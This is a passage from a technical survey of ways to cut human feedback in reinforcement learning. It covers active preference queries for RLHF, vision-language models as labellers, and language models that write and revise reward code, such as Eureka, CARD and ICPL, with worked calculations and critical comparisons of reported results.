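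Asghari and colleagues tested this approach on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. It matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The earlier methods they cite had reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

They also predict that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold saving, but they had only 200,000 training prompts and ran neither experiment. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate, the average chance that the judge prefers its replies to those of the starting model:

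$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. If both curves hold, the number of labels that offline RLHF needs grows as a power of the number that the new algorithm uses. For the saving to rise from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, that power must be about 2.2. If it were a tenth lower, the saving at a million labels would be only about 430 times. The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times more labels than anyone collected in the experiment.

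No people took part in the measured comparison either. The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it also scored the final win rates. Its choices included random variation, but it doesn't get tired or change its standards as a person might. Saving labels also takes extra computing, since the language model writes 16 replies for every two that the judge sees.

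A version that updated continuously but asked about random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, so better questions don't account for all of the tenfold saving. That version is the fairer baseline for judging the choice of questions. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active selection with a similar baseline and found no consistent benefit. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices. Their active method looked for prompts on which the model was uncertain and for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection. The clearest benefit was on a small Gemma model, where active selection prevented the severe damage to general abilities that occurred in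 some runs with random pairs.

Oh and colleagues suspect that a modern model's own replies are already varied enough for it to learn well from random pairs, though they tested only one selection method. Asghari and colleagues found that training without a reward model wasn't competitive in their own setup, which is compatible with Oh and colleagues' result.

Choosing pairs helped more when the replies came from many different models. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used replies from 30 language models and matched or beat fixed ways of pairing replies with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Their best methods looked for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The winner of such a pair is easy to guess, so each answer gives less information. But the pairs also serve as training examples for the language model, which may learn more from a clear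 contrast than from two replies of similar quality. Researchers still don't agree on what makes a question good. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the standard criteria from experimental design don't suit preferences, and report that their own criteria need fewer labels.

### Letting an AI model answer

The number of human comparisons can also fall to zero if an AI model makes them. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. A person writes one sentence describing the goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope". The system then picks two random images from the robot's experience and asks the vision-language model to describe each one and compare how well they achieve the goal. A second prompt asks the model to use this analysis to choose the first image, the second or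 neither. The system discards the pair if the model chooses neither, and otherwise trains an ordinary reward model on the choice. The rest of the method is the same as in PEBBLE.

Wang and colleagues tried seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. On all but cloth folding, the robot did at least as well as it did when trained on choices based on the ground-truth reward. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because that reward also gives points for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary. Google's Gemini-Pro did badly at cloth folding, so the researchers switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task, but its usage limits allowed only 500 queries.

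Each comparison was no more informative than before. The budget for each of the three robot-arm tasks was 20,000 queries, which would take a person 17 to 28 hours to answer. The vision-language model was right more often than wrong on every task, but like a person it made more mistakes when the two images were similar. The researchers also helped it on the robot-arm tasks by making the arm invisible in the images, moving the camera so that the object was easy to see, and starting the gripper close to the object.

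Comparing single images solves the credit assignment problem, since each answer applies to one moment, but a single image often isn't enough to judge running or jumping. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) instead shows the vision-language model videos and also asks it how important each frame is. The reward model then learns to spread its reward over the clip roughly in proportion to these importance ratings.

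These systems save the person's time, but they also replace the person's judgement. Someone watching the videos might notice that the robot yanks the drawer open too hard, even if they hadn't thought to mention it beforehand. A vision-language model can judge the videos only by the written goal and whatever it learned in training about how a drawer should open. Wang and colleagues warn that the robot may inherit the model's biases, and advise checking its behaviour before any safety-critical use.

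Ni and colleagues also give the neural network less to learn. A language model first writes part of the reward as code, using named quantities such as the position of a nail, and the network only has to add what the code misses.

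## How can a language model write a reward function and improve it without human comparisons?

A language model can also write the entire reward as code, so there is no reward model to train and no comparisons to collect. Another program uses the code to train a policy, measures the result and sends the measurements back to the language model, which revises the code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compiling a verbal description into an executable reward function. The method still needs a way to measure the result, which in most of these systems is a score or a success test that a person wrote beforehand.

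### From variable names to a function

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, give OpenAI's GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the agent observes. Standard instructions ask for a Python function and forbid variables that the simulator doesn't have. In simplified form, one of GPT-4's rewards for the running humanoid was:

```python
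def compute_reward(forward_velocity, torso_height):
    speed = exp(forward_velocity)
    posture = exp(torso_height)
    return speed + posture, {"speed": speed, "posture": posture}
```

The agent trains on the first output, the total reward. The second output lists the value of each named component. The system records these values during training as a reward trace and includes the trace in a written summary that Ma and colleagues call reward reflection.

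A new reward model has to learn from comparisons which of its inputs is forward speed. Here GPT-4 can identify it from the names in the simulator's code, and it has learned from human writing that runners move forward and stay upright. Most of the trial and error goes into finding how to scale and combine the reward terms, which can't be read from the names.

### From judging behaviour to writing code

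In an earlier approach, the language model acted as the reward function. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, turned the outcome of each episode into text and asked GPT-3 whether it matched what the user wanted. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The agent had to learn a user's standards, such as rejecting any offer below 30%.

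With ten labelled examples of the user's choices, GPT-3 judged about as accurately as a small model trained on the same examples. With a single example and a short explanation, only GPT-3 stayed accurate. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of 32%.

A yes or no at the end of an episode is a sparse reward, though, and the language model has to judge every episode. In the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues could collect GPT-3's answers for 50 possible offers and reuse them. That wouldn't work for a humanoid, because its movements differ slightly in each episode. Reward code avoids both problems because the language model writes it once and the computer can then run it at every step.

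Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, took a step towards code. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the desired motion in words, then turns that description into settings for reward terms that engineers have already written:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, such as a torso height of 1.1 metres. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. If the penalty is the absolute gap and the weight is 2, a robot with its torso at 0.8 metres loses 0.6 points a step. The system uses a planner rather than training a policy, and the planner recalculates the best next actions as the robot moves. The user sees the result immediately and can ask for changes. A simulated four-legged robot stood up and moonwalked after four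 instructions.

The system solved about 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% when GPT-4 combined ready-made skills instead of setting rewards. Without the template, GPT-4 often left out necessary steps. When the task was to open a drawer, for example, it rewarded opening the drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

The fixed terms also limit what GPT-4 can express, and each new type of robot needs its own template. When Ma and colleagues adapted the method to their humanoid, GPT-4 set a target height, a target speed and a heading. The resulting policy did no better than one trained directly on the ground-truth score.

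*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the ready-made terms and let GPT-4 write any reward code, including conditions that change the reward from one stage of a task to the next. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, agents trained with this code learned about as well as, or better than, agents trained with rewards written by experts. They did better at opening a door because GPT-4's reward left out the expert's final stage, which was for holding the door still. This made the task easier to learn but changed how the robot finished it.

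### How Eureka searches for a better reward

Text2Reward can repair code that crashes, but it relies on a person to say what is wrong with the resulting behaviour. Eureka automates that part too. It looks for the code $R$ that maximises $F(A(R))$, where $A$ is the reinforcement learning algorithm that turns a reward into a policy and $F$ is the ground-truth score of that policy. Nobody can calculate the best edit directly, because the score of a new reward is unknown until a policy has trained on it. Eureka therefore works by trial and error:

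1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from the same prompt.
2. The system trains a policy on each function that runs without errors.
3. It scores the policies with the ground-truth measure.
4. It keeps the function that produced the best policy and summarises its training, with the reward trace and the score at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives that function and the summary, along with tips for interpreting it, and writes 16 new versions.

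A full search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches from scratch for each task, so they tried up to 400 reward functions per task. Each search took less than a day on eight high-end graphics processors.

Writing 16 functions at once protects against broken code. If each function had a 50% chance of failing to run, independently of the others, all 16 would fail only about once in 65,000 rounds.

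The humanoid shows how the reward trace helps. These are four of the ten snapshots from training on the code above:

| | First | Fourth | Seventh | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Ground-truth score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |

According to the tips, a component that hardly changes is one that training can't improve as written. GPT-4 remarked that posture had little impact, and replaced $e^{v} + e^{h}$ with

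$$e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a \rVert/5}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $h$ is the torso height and $\lVert a \rVert$ is the size of the action, so the last term penalises effort. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The new formula gives height more weight relative to speed. Dividing the height by 10 flattens the posture term further, but the speed term shrank far more. For a humanoid running at 5 metres per second with its torso at 1.2 metres, an extra 0.1 metres per second used to earn about 45 times as much as an extra 0.1 metres of height, and now earns about 5 times as much. Some of the improvement may also be luck, since Eureka trains each of 16 candidates only once and picks the best.

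Two other experiments suggest that the feedback helps. When GPT-4 received the scores without the component values, average performance on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%. The best of 32 reward functions written without any feedback also did worse than the best from two rounds of 16 with feedback in between.

### Results against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, each of which came with a reward written by experts. The tasks were the nine standard ones, including the humanoid, and 20 that require a pair of robot hands. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of the 29. This count seems to include ties, because in the detailed results they describe Eureka as matching or exceeding the experts on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 with two hands.

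The nine standard tasks have scores in different units, so the researchers convert them to a common scale:

$$\text{human normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the ground-truth score, and "human" is the result of training on the expert's reward. If direct training scores 2, the expert's reward 5 and Eureka's reward 6.5, Eureka's normalised score is 1.5, a 50% improvement on the expert. The average improvement over all 29 tasks was 52%. The researchers limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results wouldn't dominate this average. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet would otherwise have counted as 11.98.

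The researchers used training settings that suited the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had a large advantage, because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the comparison. The experts may have wanted more than that score measures. On an older version of the Farama Foundation's humanoid, for example, Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official reward, which also covers posture and effort.

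Eureka could also improve the experts' rewards. On several two-handed tasks, starting from the expert's code gave better results than either the expert's reward or Eureka alone. In a task of pouring from a kettle into a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The new code used the same distances between hands, kettle and bucket as the expert's, but changed their scale and weights. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. They also cite a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said their own rewards were suboptimal.

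### If someone can write the score, why not train on it?

Eureka needs a score good enough to pick the best of hundreds of policies, and a person who can provide one seems to need little help designing a reward. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that needing such a score is a limitation.

A score can be easy to state and still be nearly useless for training. The kettle task's score is one line of code that gives 1 if the spout is close enough to the bucket and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy will almost never earn the 1, though the same line works well for ranking finished policies. The difficult part is writing a dense reward that leads the agent first to the handles and then to the bucket, which Eureka does. Eureka can run into the same problem if all 16 candidates score 0, because only the reward traces can then guide the next revision.

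This reply is less convincing for the humanoid task, because an agent can train directly on that task's score. The score doesn't measure how the humanoid runs, and a better search for high scores won't fix that. Ma and colleagues give "running in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to specify mathematically.

In such cases, a person's comments replaced the score and the reward trace. GPT-4 wrote one reward function at a time, and the person described what was wrong with the result. With the first function, the humanoid moved in squat jumps. With the second, it alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck, and with the third, it hopped on one foot. In the fourth comment, the person pointed out that GPT-4's latest code had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and GPT-4 put it back.

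Twenty students who hadn't worked on the project then compared the final humanoid with the one trained on Eureka's best score-driven reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid shaped by comments, although it ran a bit slower.

Four comments are far fewer than the hundreds of comparisons that a reward model needs. A comment can carry much more information than a choice between two videos, which gives at most one bit. For example, "the torso is very low" identifies a fault that would otherwise have to be inferred from such choices. However, this was one demonstration on one task, and the fourth comment required someone to read the code as well as watch the video.

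Xie and colleagues also used comments to improve a reward for stacking one cube on another with a robot arm. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from an expert's reward for a similar task, but helped less when it had started without an example. The researchers wrote the comments themselves. Some wishes are also hard to put into words. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues give the example of "walk gracefully".

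### Checking the code before training on it

Eureka uses most of its compute on reward functions that it then discards. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a method that tries to catch bad revisions before training. CARD trains one policy on the first version of the reward code and stores some of the trajectories, marked as successes or failures. When GPT-4 revises the code, CARD uses the new version to recalculate the rewards of the stored trajectories. If the new code ranks successes above failures often enough (the threshold is 80%), CARD trains a policy on it. Otherwise it skips training and shows GPT-4 how often the order was wrong, with two trajectories as examples.

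CARD compares the average reward per step, which is fairer to short trajectories, because episodes often end as soon as the robot succeeds. Suppose a success takes 50 steps at 2 points each and a failure lasts 200 steps at 1 point each. The success has the higher average, so the code passes the check, but the failure has the higher total, 200 points against 100. Unless later rewards count for much less, an agent trained on this code would do better to stall for 200 steps than to finish the task.

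CARD's rewards were better than the experts' on three of 12 robot-arm tasks and comparable on seven. CARD did at least as well as Eureka on every task, while using about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) per task instead of about 663,000. Most of that saving must come from making fewer queries to the language model rather than from the check. CARD writes one candidate at a time and revises it twice, so it needs three queries, while Eureka needs 96. With only two revisions, the check can skip little training.

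A third revision improved performance on some of the harder tasks but lowered it considerably on two others, perhaps because GPT-4 kept changing code that already worked.

CARD avoids Eureka's graded score, but it still needs to know which trajectories succeeded. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, replace that knowledge with a single expert demonstration. They work with recorded data only, so the agent can't try anything out in a simulator. PROF assumes that a good reward function gives the expert at least as much reward as any other trajectory in the data, and more than copies of the expert's trajectory with random noise added to the observations and actions. It rates each candidate with a dominance score:

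$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the share of recorded trajectories that earn no more than the expert, and $p_{\text{noise}}$ is the share of noisy copies that earn less, both with a small tolerance. If the expert at least matches 90% of the recorded trajectories and beats 70% of the noisy copies, the candidate scores 0.8. The calculation needs no policy training, so PROF can compare many candidates cheaply.

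PROF improves the code by having the language model explain why the highest-scoring candidate is better than the lowest-scoring one, turn the explanation into suggestions, and rewrite the code accordingly. On many of the datasets in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning, PROF matched or beat strong earlier methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

A high dominance score shows only that the code separates the expert's trajectories from the others. Code that rewards an incidental habit of the expert, such as swinging its arms, could also score high. PROF also needs someone who can demonstrate the task.

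## How are reward programs refined from people's rankings of policy videos?

Eureka can work without a ground-truth score if a person describes in words what is wrong with each agent. In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) requires less from the person, who watches videos of six trained agents and picks the best and the worst. A language model then uses that choice to revise the reward code. The first version of the paper, *Few-Shot In-Context Preference Learning Using Large Language Models* (Yu, Lu and colleagues), appeared as a preprint in October 2024. Yu and colleagues published the final version, with the same algorithm, at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026.

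"In-context" means that the language model learns about the person's choices only from text that the system adds to its prompt, while its weights stay fixed.

### The algorithm

The language model starts with the same task description and simulator code as in Eureka. ICPL then runs for five rounds:

1. The language model writes six reward functions. If any of them fails to run, it writes replacements until all six work.
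2. The system trains a new policy on each function with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and makes a video of each finished agent.
3. The person picks the best video and the worst.
4. From the second round on, another language model describes how the winning program differs from the previous round's winner.
5. The system puts the best and worst programs into a new prompt. It adds their reward traces, the traces of all earlier winners and the descriptions of how each winner differs from the one before. The language model then writes six more functions.

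After the fifth round, the person compares the five winning videos and picks one. The result is the reward function used to train the policy in that video. A full run trains 30 policies. With simulated preferences, a run took less than a day on one machine.

The prompt gets longer with each round, but it never holds more than two programs. It contains two programs and two traces after the first round, and two programs, five traces and three descriptions of differences after the fourth. The code of earlier winners is gone, though the language model could partly reconstruct it by undoing the changes described. Eureka keeps only the latest winner and the summary of its training. ICPL probably needs the history more, because without scores the sequence of winners is the only record of what has worked.

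Each round's winner is the best of that round's six programs, and nobody compares it with the previous winner until the end. If all six programs in round four are worse than the winner of round three, the language model still builds on the best of those six rather than returning to the earlier winner. The final comparison keeps a bad round from spoiling the result because it includes the earlier winner.

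### What the prompt asks for

Most of the prompt's wording comes from Eureka, including the rules on output and variables. Yu and colleagues ask the language model to act as a reward engineer and to go through the trace of every component before writing any code. The model should rescale, rewrite or drop a component whose value hardly changed during training, and scale down one that is much larger than the others. Yu and colleagues also suggest transforming components with a function such as an exponential to keep them in a fixed range, and require a separate "temperature" for each transformed component.

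The temperature sets how sharply a component responds. In the term $e^{v/T}$, where $v$ is speed and $T$ is the temperature, an extra metre per second multiplies the reward by 2.7 if $T$ is 1, but by only 1.2 if $T$ is 5. Many of the revisions in the published examples change numbers like the temperature.

Ma and colleagues also included a tip in Eureka's prompt to rewrite the whole reward function if the success rate stayed near zero. ICPL omits this tip because it has no success rate to show. Its prompt instead includes the person's choice, which it describes as the most important information. The prompt labels the winner as the good example and the loser as the bad one, and instructs the language model to modify the good example and not to build on the bad one's code.

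The bad example gives ICPL's language model something to compare with the good one. Suppose both programs reward speed and upright posture, but the losing one also has a large penalty for effort. The penalty is then the most obvious explanation for the loss, and the language model couldn't have found it from the winning program alone. But two programs usually differ in several ways, and one choice can't show which difference mattered. The language model therefore has to work out which terms of a program led to the preference. This is the same credit assignment problem that a reward model faces with the steps of a clip. The traces help because they show which terms the agent managed to increase.

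### Why five rounds count as 49 queries

The person makes only eleven choices, picking the best and worst video in each of five rounds and one overall winner. Human input in RLHF is counted in pairwise comparisons, so Yu and colleagues convert these choices into the number of comparisons needed to reach them.

Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons. The person compares the first two, then the better one with the third, and so on, and each comparison eliminates one video. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes four more. That makes nine per round and 45 for all five rounds. Choosing the best of the five winners takes another four. With $K$ videos per round and $N$ rounds, the total is

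$$Q = N\big[(K-1) + (K-2)\big] + (N-1) = 2N(K-1) - 1$$

which is 49 for $K = 6$ and $N = 5$.

The count is higher than necessary. A person could split the six videos into three pairs and compare the two videos in each pair, then find the best of the three winners with two comparisons and the worst of the three losers with two more. This takes seven comparisons per round instead of nine, or 39 in total. Choosing the worst video in round five is also unnecessary, since there is no sixth round to use it.

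However, a query in ICPL can take longer to answer. Christiano and colleagues measured answer times of three to five seconds for clips of one or two seconds, while ICPL shows videos of complete behaviour.

### How much the answers can tell the language model

Naming the best and worst of six videos gives at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits, per round. The final choice among five winners gives at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3. The whole run therefore gives at most

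$$5 \log_2 30 + \log_2 5 \approx 26.9 \text{ bits}$$

This is less than the 49 bits that 49 comparisons could provide, because many sequences of comparisons lead to the same best and worst videos. ICPL passes on only those two choices, not how the other four videos compare.

Twenty-seven bits can distinguish about 120 million sets of answers, but even a short reward program has far more possible versions than that. The final humanoid program below has eight numerical constants. If each could take 100 different values, choosing all eight would require 53 bits, about twice the 27 the person can supply. Choosing the variables and formulas would require still more. Most of the information that determines the reward must therefore come from the language model's prior knowledge, the task description and the traces.

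The traces can easily contain more than 27 bits, and they require no effort from the person. But they only record how training went, so a trace can show that the posture term stayed flat but not that the person found the gait ugly. The person can convey wishes that aren't in the written task description only through the 27 bits of feedback.

Whether choosing the best and worst videos is enough depends on what the language model proposes. If one of the first six humanoids tries to jump with both legs, the person can pick it, and the next six programs will build on it. If all six lift one leg and push off with the other, the person has no way to ask for a two-legged jump by choosing the best and worst. Yu and colleagues observed that results depended on how varied the first batch was, and they list relying on the language model for this variety as a limitation.

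### A worked example: making a humanoid run faster

Yu and colleagues publish the best program from each round of one humanoid run. A script simulated the preferences in this run by marking the program with the highest task score in each round as good and the one with the lowest as bad. GPT-4 received only these labels, not the scores or the formula behind them. The score is the distance gained per step, which amounts to forward speed. This version of the humanoid has 108 observation values and 21 action values.

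In simplified form, the best program of round five was:

```python
def compute_reward(speed, actions, vertical):
    fast = exp(speed - 5.0)
    near_target = exp(-0.35 * abs(speed - 5.0))
    smooth = exp(-0.1 * sum(actions**2))
    upright = exp(-1.0 * (1 - vertical))
    total = 0.7*fast + 0.1*near_target + 0.1*smooth + 0.1*upright
    return total, {"fast": fast, "near_target": near_target,
                   "smooth": smooth, "upright": upright}
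```

The first term, `fast`, is close to zero for a humanoid that stands still, 1 at 5 metres per second and 20 at 8 metres per second. It has no upper limit.

The second term, `near_target`, is highest at exactly 5 metres per second, even though the agent should run as fast as possible. This does little harm, because going from 8 to 9 metres per second lowers this term by 0.01 points after weighting but raises the first by 24. The second term also helps early in training. When a humanoid speeds up from a standstill to 1 metre per second, the first term adds only 0.008 points, and the second adds almost as much.

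The third term, `smooth`, is 1 if the humanoid applies no force and shrinks as its actions get larger. The last term, `upright`, is 1 when the torso points straight up (`vertical` is 1) and 0.37 when it lies flat (`vertical` is 0).

The earlier programs had the same structure without the upright term:

| Round | Weight of `fast` | Weight of `near_target` | Weight of `smooth` | Weight of `upright` | Other changes | Score |
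|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | 5.803 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | None | 6.113 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | Steeper penalty for effort (0.1 to 0.15) | 7.915 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | Gentler penalties for effort (back to 0.1) and for missing the target speed (0.5 to 0.35) | 8.125 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Upright term added | 8.23 |

The changes make sense for a task about speed. GPT-4 raised the weight of speed from 0.5 to 0.8 over four rounds, then lowered it slightly in favor of posture. Yu and colleagues describe this as typical of their running tasks, where early programs mostly reward progress and later ones add terms that keep the agent stable. They take this as a sign that the feedback changes the reward as well as selecting among samples.

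It is harder to tell which edits made the humanoid faster. About three quarters of the improvement came in round three, and the upright term in round five added only 0.1. Yet the new weights barely change the reward for a fast runner, because at 8 metres per second the first term already supplies about 97% of the reward under the round-one weights.

The weights could matter more at the start of training, when the penalty for effort can exceed the reward for moving. Under the first program, speeding up from a standstill to 1 metre per second adds 0.019 points per step, while a small effort (actions whose squares sum to 1) subtracts 0.024. In round four, the same change in speed adds 0.017 and the effort subtracts only 0.010, so moving increases the reward immediately. But in round three, which had the big jump in score, the gain was 0.016 and the penalty 0.021, about the same net loss as in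 round one. This calculation is rough, since the agent also takes later rewards into account, but it suggests that part of the jump was luck. Each program trained only one policy, and the table shows the best of six each time.

Luck is less likely to explain the whole run. If the feedback had made no difference, the five scores would have come out in rising order only once in 120 runs. The researchers did five runs on this task, so the chance of at least one rising sequence was about 4%. But they picked this run as an illustration, and GPT-4 might have added an upright term whichever program had won, since it was prompted for an improved reward every time.

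### How this differs from fitting a reward model

Fitting a reward model is a form of statistical estimation. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the Bradley-Terry formula is a binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options, and training maximises the likelihood of people's answers. The developer can check at any time how well the model reproduces those answers. In one of the reward-model methods that Yu and colleagues use for comparison, each update ends early once the model predicts more than 97% of the answers correctly.

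ICPL maximises no likelihood. The paper does define what success would mean. A policy $\pi$ satisfies a preference for trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 if it is more likely to produce trajectory 1, and the loss to minimise is

$$L(\pi, \tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = -\big(\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau_1) - \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau_2)\big)$$

summed over all preferences. But the algorithm never calculates this loss. The language model reads which program won and writes code that should do better, and nothing guarantees that the new code agrees with the earlier rankings. A new program could give the worst humanoid of the previous round a higher total reward than the best one, and the system would still spend hours training a policy on it.

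The system could check each new reward program against the person's earlier choices without asking them anything further. Each choice of a best and worst video implies nine ordered pairs, because the best video beats the other five and the worst also loses to the remaining four. Four rounds give 36 pairs. The system could save the trajectories, run each new program on them and count how many pairs the program orders correctly. CARD does something similar with successes and failures.

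Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built such a check for a racing game in which training a full-strength agent takes about ten days. A vision-language model compares every pair of newly trained drivers, and the system saves all its answers. When a language model writes new reward programs, the system rates each one with a trajectory alignment coefficient:

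$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of saved comparisons and $P$ is the number that the program orders the same way, using the average reward per step. A program that agrees with 45 of 60 comparisons scores 0.5. Full agreement gives 1, and random rewards would score about 0. The system then trains agents only on the programs with the highest coefficients.

Such a filter can remove only code that gets the order wrong. It would probably not have helped with the humanoid above, because all five programs reward speed so heavily that they would rank runners in much the same order, with fast ones above slow ones. It also can't show whether an agent will learn well from a program, which is why ICPL trains a policy on each one.

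ICPL also discards more of its evidence than reward-model training does. In each round, four of the six programs are neither best nor worst, and ICPL never shows them to the language model again. Over a full run, it drops 20 of the 30 programs this way. If the runner-up produced a slightly slower gait but had a useful term for balance, that term is lost unless the language model generates it again. A reward model usually keeps old answers in its training data, so an early comparison can still correct an error late in training.

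In return, ICPL avoids the uninformative early questions that slow the training of reward models. Every video shows a policy that has finished training, so even the first question is about six policies that were trained to run.

ICPL treats a person's judgment of a video as a judgment of the reward program used to train the policy it shows. A good reward function can therefore finish last because its single training run went badly. The next prompt then presents that function to the language model as the bad example, with an instruction not to build on it. RLHF doesn't have this problem because each answer is only about two recorded trajectories, and it stays true however they were produced.

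## How do the results compare with RLHF and with ground-truth rewards?

In simulation, ICPL with 49 queries did better than three RLHF methods that used up to 15,000, and about as well as Eureka, which uses the ground-truth score. On most tasks, ICPL's lead over RLHF comes mainly from what GPT-4 had learned before it received any feedback. The rankings clearly improved the results on two tasks, but on the others their effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

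### The experiment

Yu and colleagues used nine tasks from the robot simulator Isaac Gym. GPT-4 wrote the reward code, and a program chose the best and worst by the ground-truth score, as in the humanoid example.

The three RLHF methods were PEBBLE, SURF and PrefPPO, which updates Christiano and colleagues' original method with the PPO learning algorithm. Each ran with query limits of 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000. A simulated judge compared their trajectories using the task's expert-written dense reward, which Yu and colleagues considered more informative than the sparse score. Eureka received the sparse score directly. To match ICPL, it wrote six working reward functions per round instead of 16 untested ones.

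The table shows five of the tasks. Ant (a four-legged robot) and Humanoid have to run fast, and are scored by their forward speed. ShadowHand and AllegroHand are robot hands that turn an object to one target orientation after another, and are scored by the number of successes in a row. Quadcopter has to hover at a fixed point, and its score is the negative of its distance from that point.

| Method | Queries | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand | AllegroHand | Quadcopter |
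|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPPO | 49 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −1.07 |
| PrefPPO | 15,000 | 4.63 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| PEBBLE | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.90 |
| PEBBLE | 1,500 | 9.36 | 4.08 | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.53 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.23 |
| SURF | 49 | 0.87 | 2.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| SURF | 15,000 | 7.86 | 3.53 | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.27 |
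| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 | 25.03 | −0.02 |
| Eureka | None (sees the score) | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 | 25.25 | −0.02 |

Two of the other four tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, were so easy that every method got the same score with 49 queries. ICPL also beat every baseline at opening a cabinet and at making a robot dog follow commands.

### Is the saving thirtyfold?

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer queries than RLHF for the same or better performance. That number fits the ratio of 1,500 to 49 queries, but no task in the study shows a thirtyfold saving. A saving can be measured only if the baseline reaches the same score with more queries, and on the seven harder tasks no baseline reached ICPL's score with any number of queries tested. On the two balancing tasks, ICPL needed only the five comparisons that pick the best of the first six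 videos. The baselines failed with 5 queries and succeeded with 49, so the saving on these tasks is at most about tenfold.

More queries also stopped helping on some tasks. PEBBLE's score on Ant rose from 5.99 with 49 queries to 9.36 with 1,500, then fell to 8.54 with 15,000. On the robot hands, every baseline averaged less than one success at every query budget, and PEBBLE did no better on ShadowHand with 15,000 queries than with 49. This suggests that a shortage of queries was not the main problem.

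### Why 15,000 answers didn't teach a robot hand

The judge's dense reward works well on the robot hands, so it doesn't explain the baselines' low scores there. The study doesn't show how well an agent does when it trains directly on that reward, but two other papers do. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) reports scores of 6.00 on ShadowHand and 11.57 on AllegroHand, and *RF-Agent* (2026) reports 8.56 and 11.41. In both papers, agents that trained on the sparse score alone got no more than 0.06 on either hand. The baselines had 15,000 correct answers from the judge, but their scores are much closer to those of the sparse-score agents than to those of the dense-reward agents.

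One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues changed the baselines to compare whole trajectories instead of short clips of equal length, because trajectories in Isaac Gym vary in length. Padding the short trajectories with zeros and then cutting clips didn't work. Comparing whole trajectories makes credit assignment harder, because one answer can cover hundreds of steps instead of 25 or 50.

Differences in trajectory length also give the reward model a shortcut. If it assigns one point to every step, it predicts that the longer trajectory will be preferred, which is often correct on tasks where a fall ends the episode. The reward model could therefore reach the 97% accuracy at which PrefPPO ends each update without learning much except that falling is bad.

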